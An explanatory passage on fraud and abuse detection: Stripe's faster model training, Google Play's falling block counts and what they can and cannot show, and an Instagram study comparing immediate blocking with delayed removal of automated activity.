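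Stripe's *How we built it* (about 2023) reports that a change of design cut training time by more than 85 per cent, to under two hours, so engineers could run several experiments in a working day instead of leaving them overnight. Stripe could have gained this speed by dropping the slow part of its old model, but it refused to accept a 1.5 per cent fall in recall and redesigned the rest first. Facebook's engineers, who faced attacks that could spread within hours, put more weight on speed.

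Faster training doesn't make fraud labels arrive sooner. But Stripe's staff also met weekly to discuss new kinds of fraud, drawing partly on research on the dark web, and such research can give a defender some warning before disputes come in.

### Fewer detections, or more

Google's figures for Android apps show how much an operator's figures depend on what it counts. Google Play is Google's app store, and Play Protect is a scanner that also checks apps from elsewhere. The 2023 figures come from *Google*, a heise online news report that compares the three years.

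| Year | Apps kept out of Google Play | Developer accounts banned | New malicious apps found outside Google Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.28 million | 333,000 | |
| 2024 | 2.36 million | 158,000 | 13 million |
| 2025 | 1.75 million | 80,000 | 27 million |

In its review of 2025, Google treats the lower numbers for its store as a sign that its protections are discouraging attackers. This is plausible, especially since it had also made developers verify their identity, which makes it harder to return after a ban. But the number of blocked apps is the number of bad submissions multiplied by the share that Google catches. The 26 per cent fall from Google's 2024 figure could mean that bad submissions fell by 26 per cent, or that they stayed constant and the share caught dropped, for example from 95 to 70 per cent.

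Between 2023 and 2024, the store's account bans fell by more than half while the number of apps it blocked rose slightly. A company could have cited the drop in bans to show progress, or the rise in blocked apps to show how busy its detectors were.

Meanwhile, detections outside the store doubled. Some attackers may have moved there. Google (2023) had already reported that criminals were using apps from outside the store, with malware that changes its identifiable features, to avoid detection. But Google also increased its scanning. According to the company, Play Protect scanned more than 200 billion apps a day at the time of the 2024 count and more than 350 billion a year later. If attackers did move, the store's detectors succeeded partly by pushing them outside the store.

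By contrast, Lin and Wang report in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* (2026) that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times as many abusive free trials in February 2026 as in November 2025, and conclude that such abuse is accelerating. Better models or more AI companies offering free trials would also raise the count. Stripe's conclusion may be right, as may Google's interpretation of fewer detections as successful deterrence, but establishing either would require an estimate of what the detectors missed.

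Average response times have a similar problem, because the median number of games before a ban excludes accounts that are never banned. If Riot got better at finding cheats that had gone unnoticed for months, its median could rise, and the company would appear slower.

### Comparing blocks with delayed removal

Operators can run controlled comparisons but seldom publish them. Facebook suppressed a detector's response for small holdout groups of users. It could then check, for example, whether people rejected the friend requests that a classifier had labelled unwanted. This measures the classifier's accuracy but provides little evidence about adaptation, because an attacker who loses nearly all their messages will react in much the same way whether or not a few users remain unprotected.

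An operator has to treat some of the evaders' activity differently to find out how they react to delay. *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) did this on Instagram with services that automate customers' accounts to produce artificial activity. It compared blocking the activity, which the services can see at once, with letting it through and removing it later. The services reacted differently to the two approaches, which is direct evidence that evaders respond to how a defender acts as well as to what the detector catches.

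Instagram was a good place to try deliberate delay because an operator can delete artificial activity afterwards with little lasting harm. A bank that let known fraud through to keep thieves from learning what it can detect might never recover the money.
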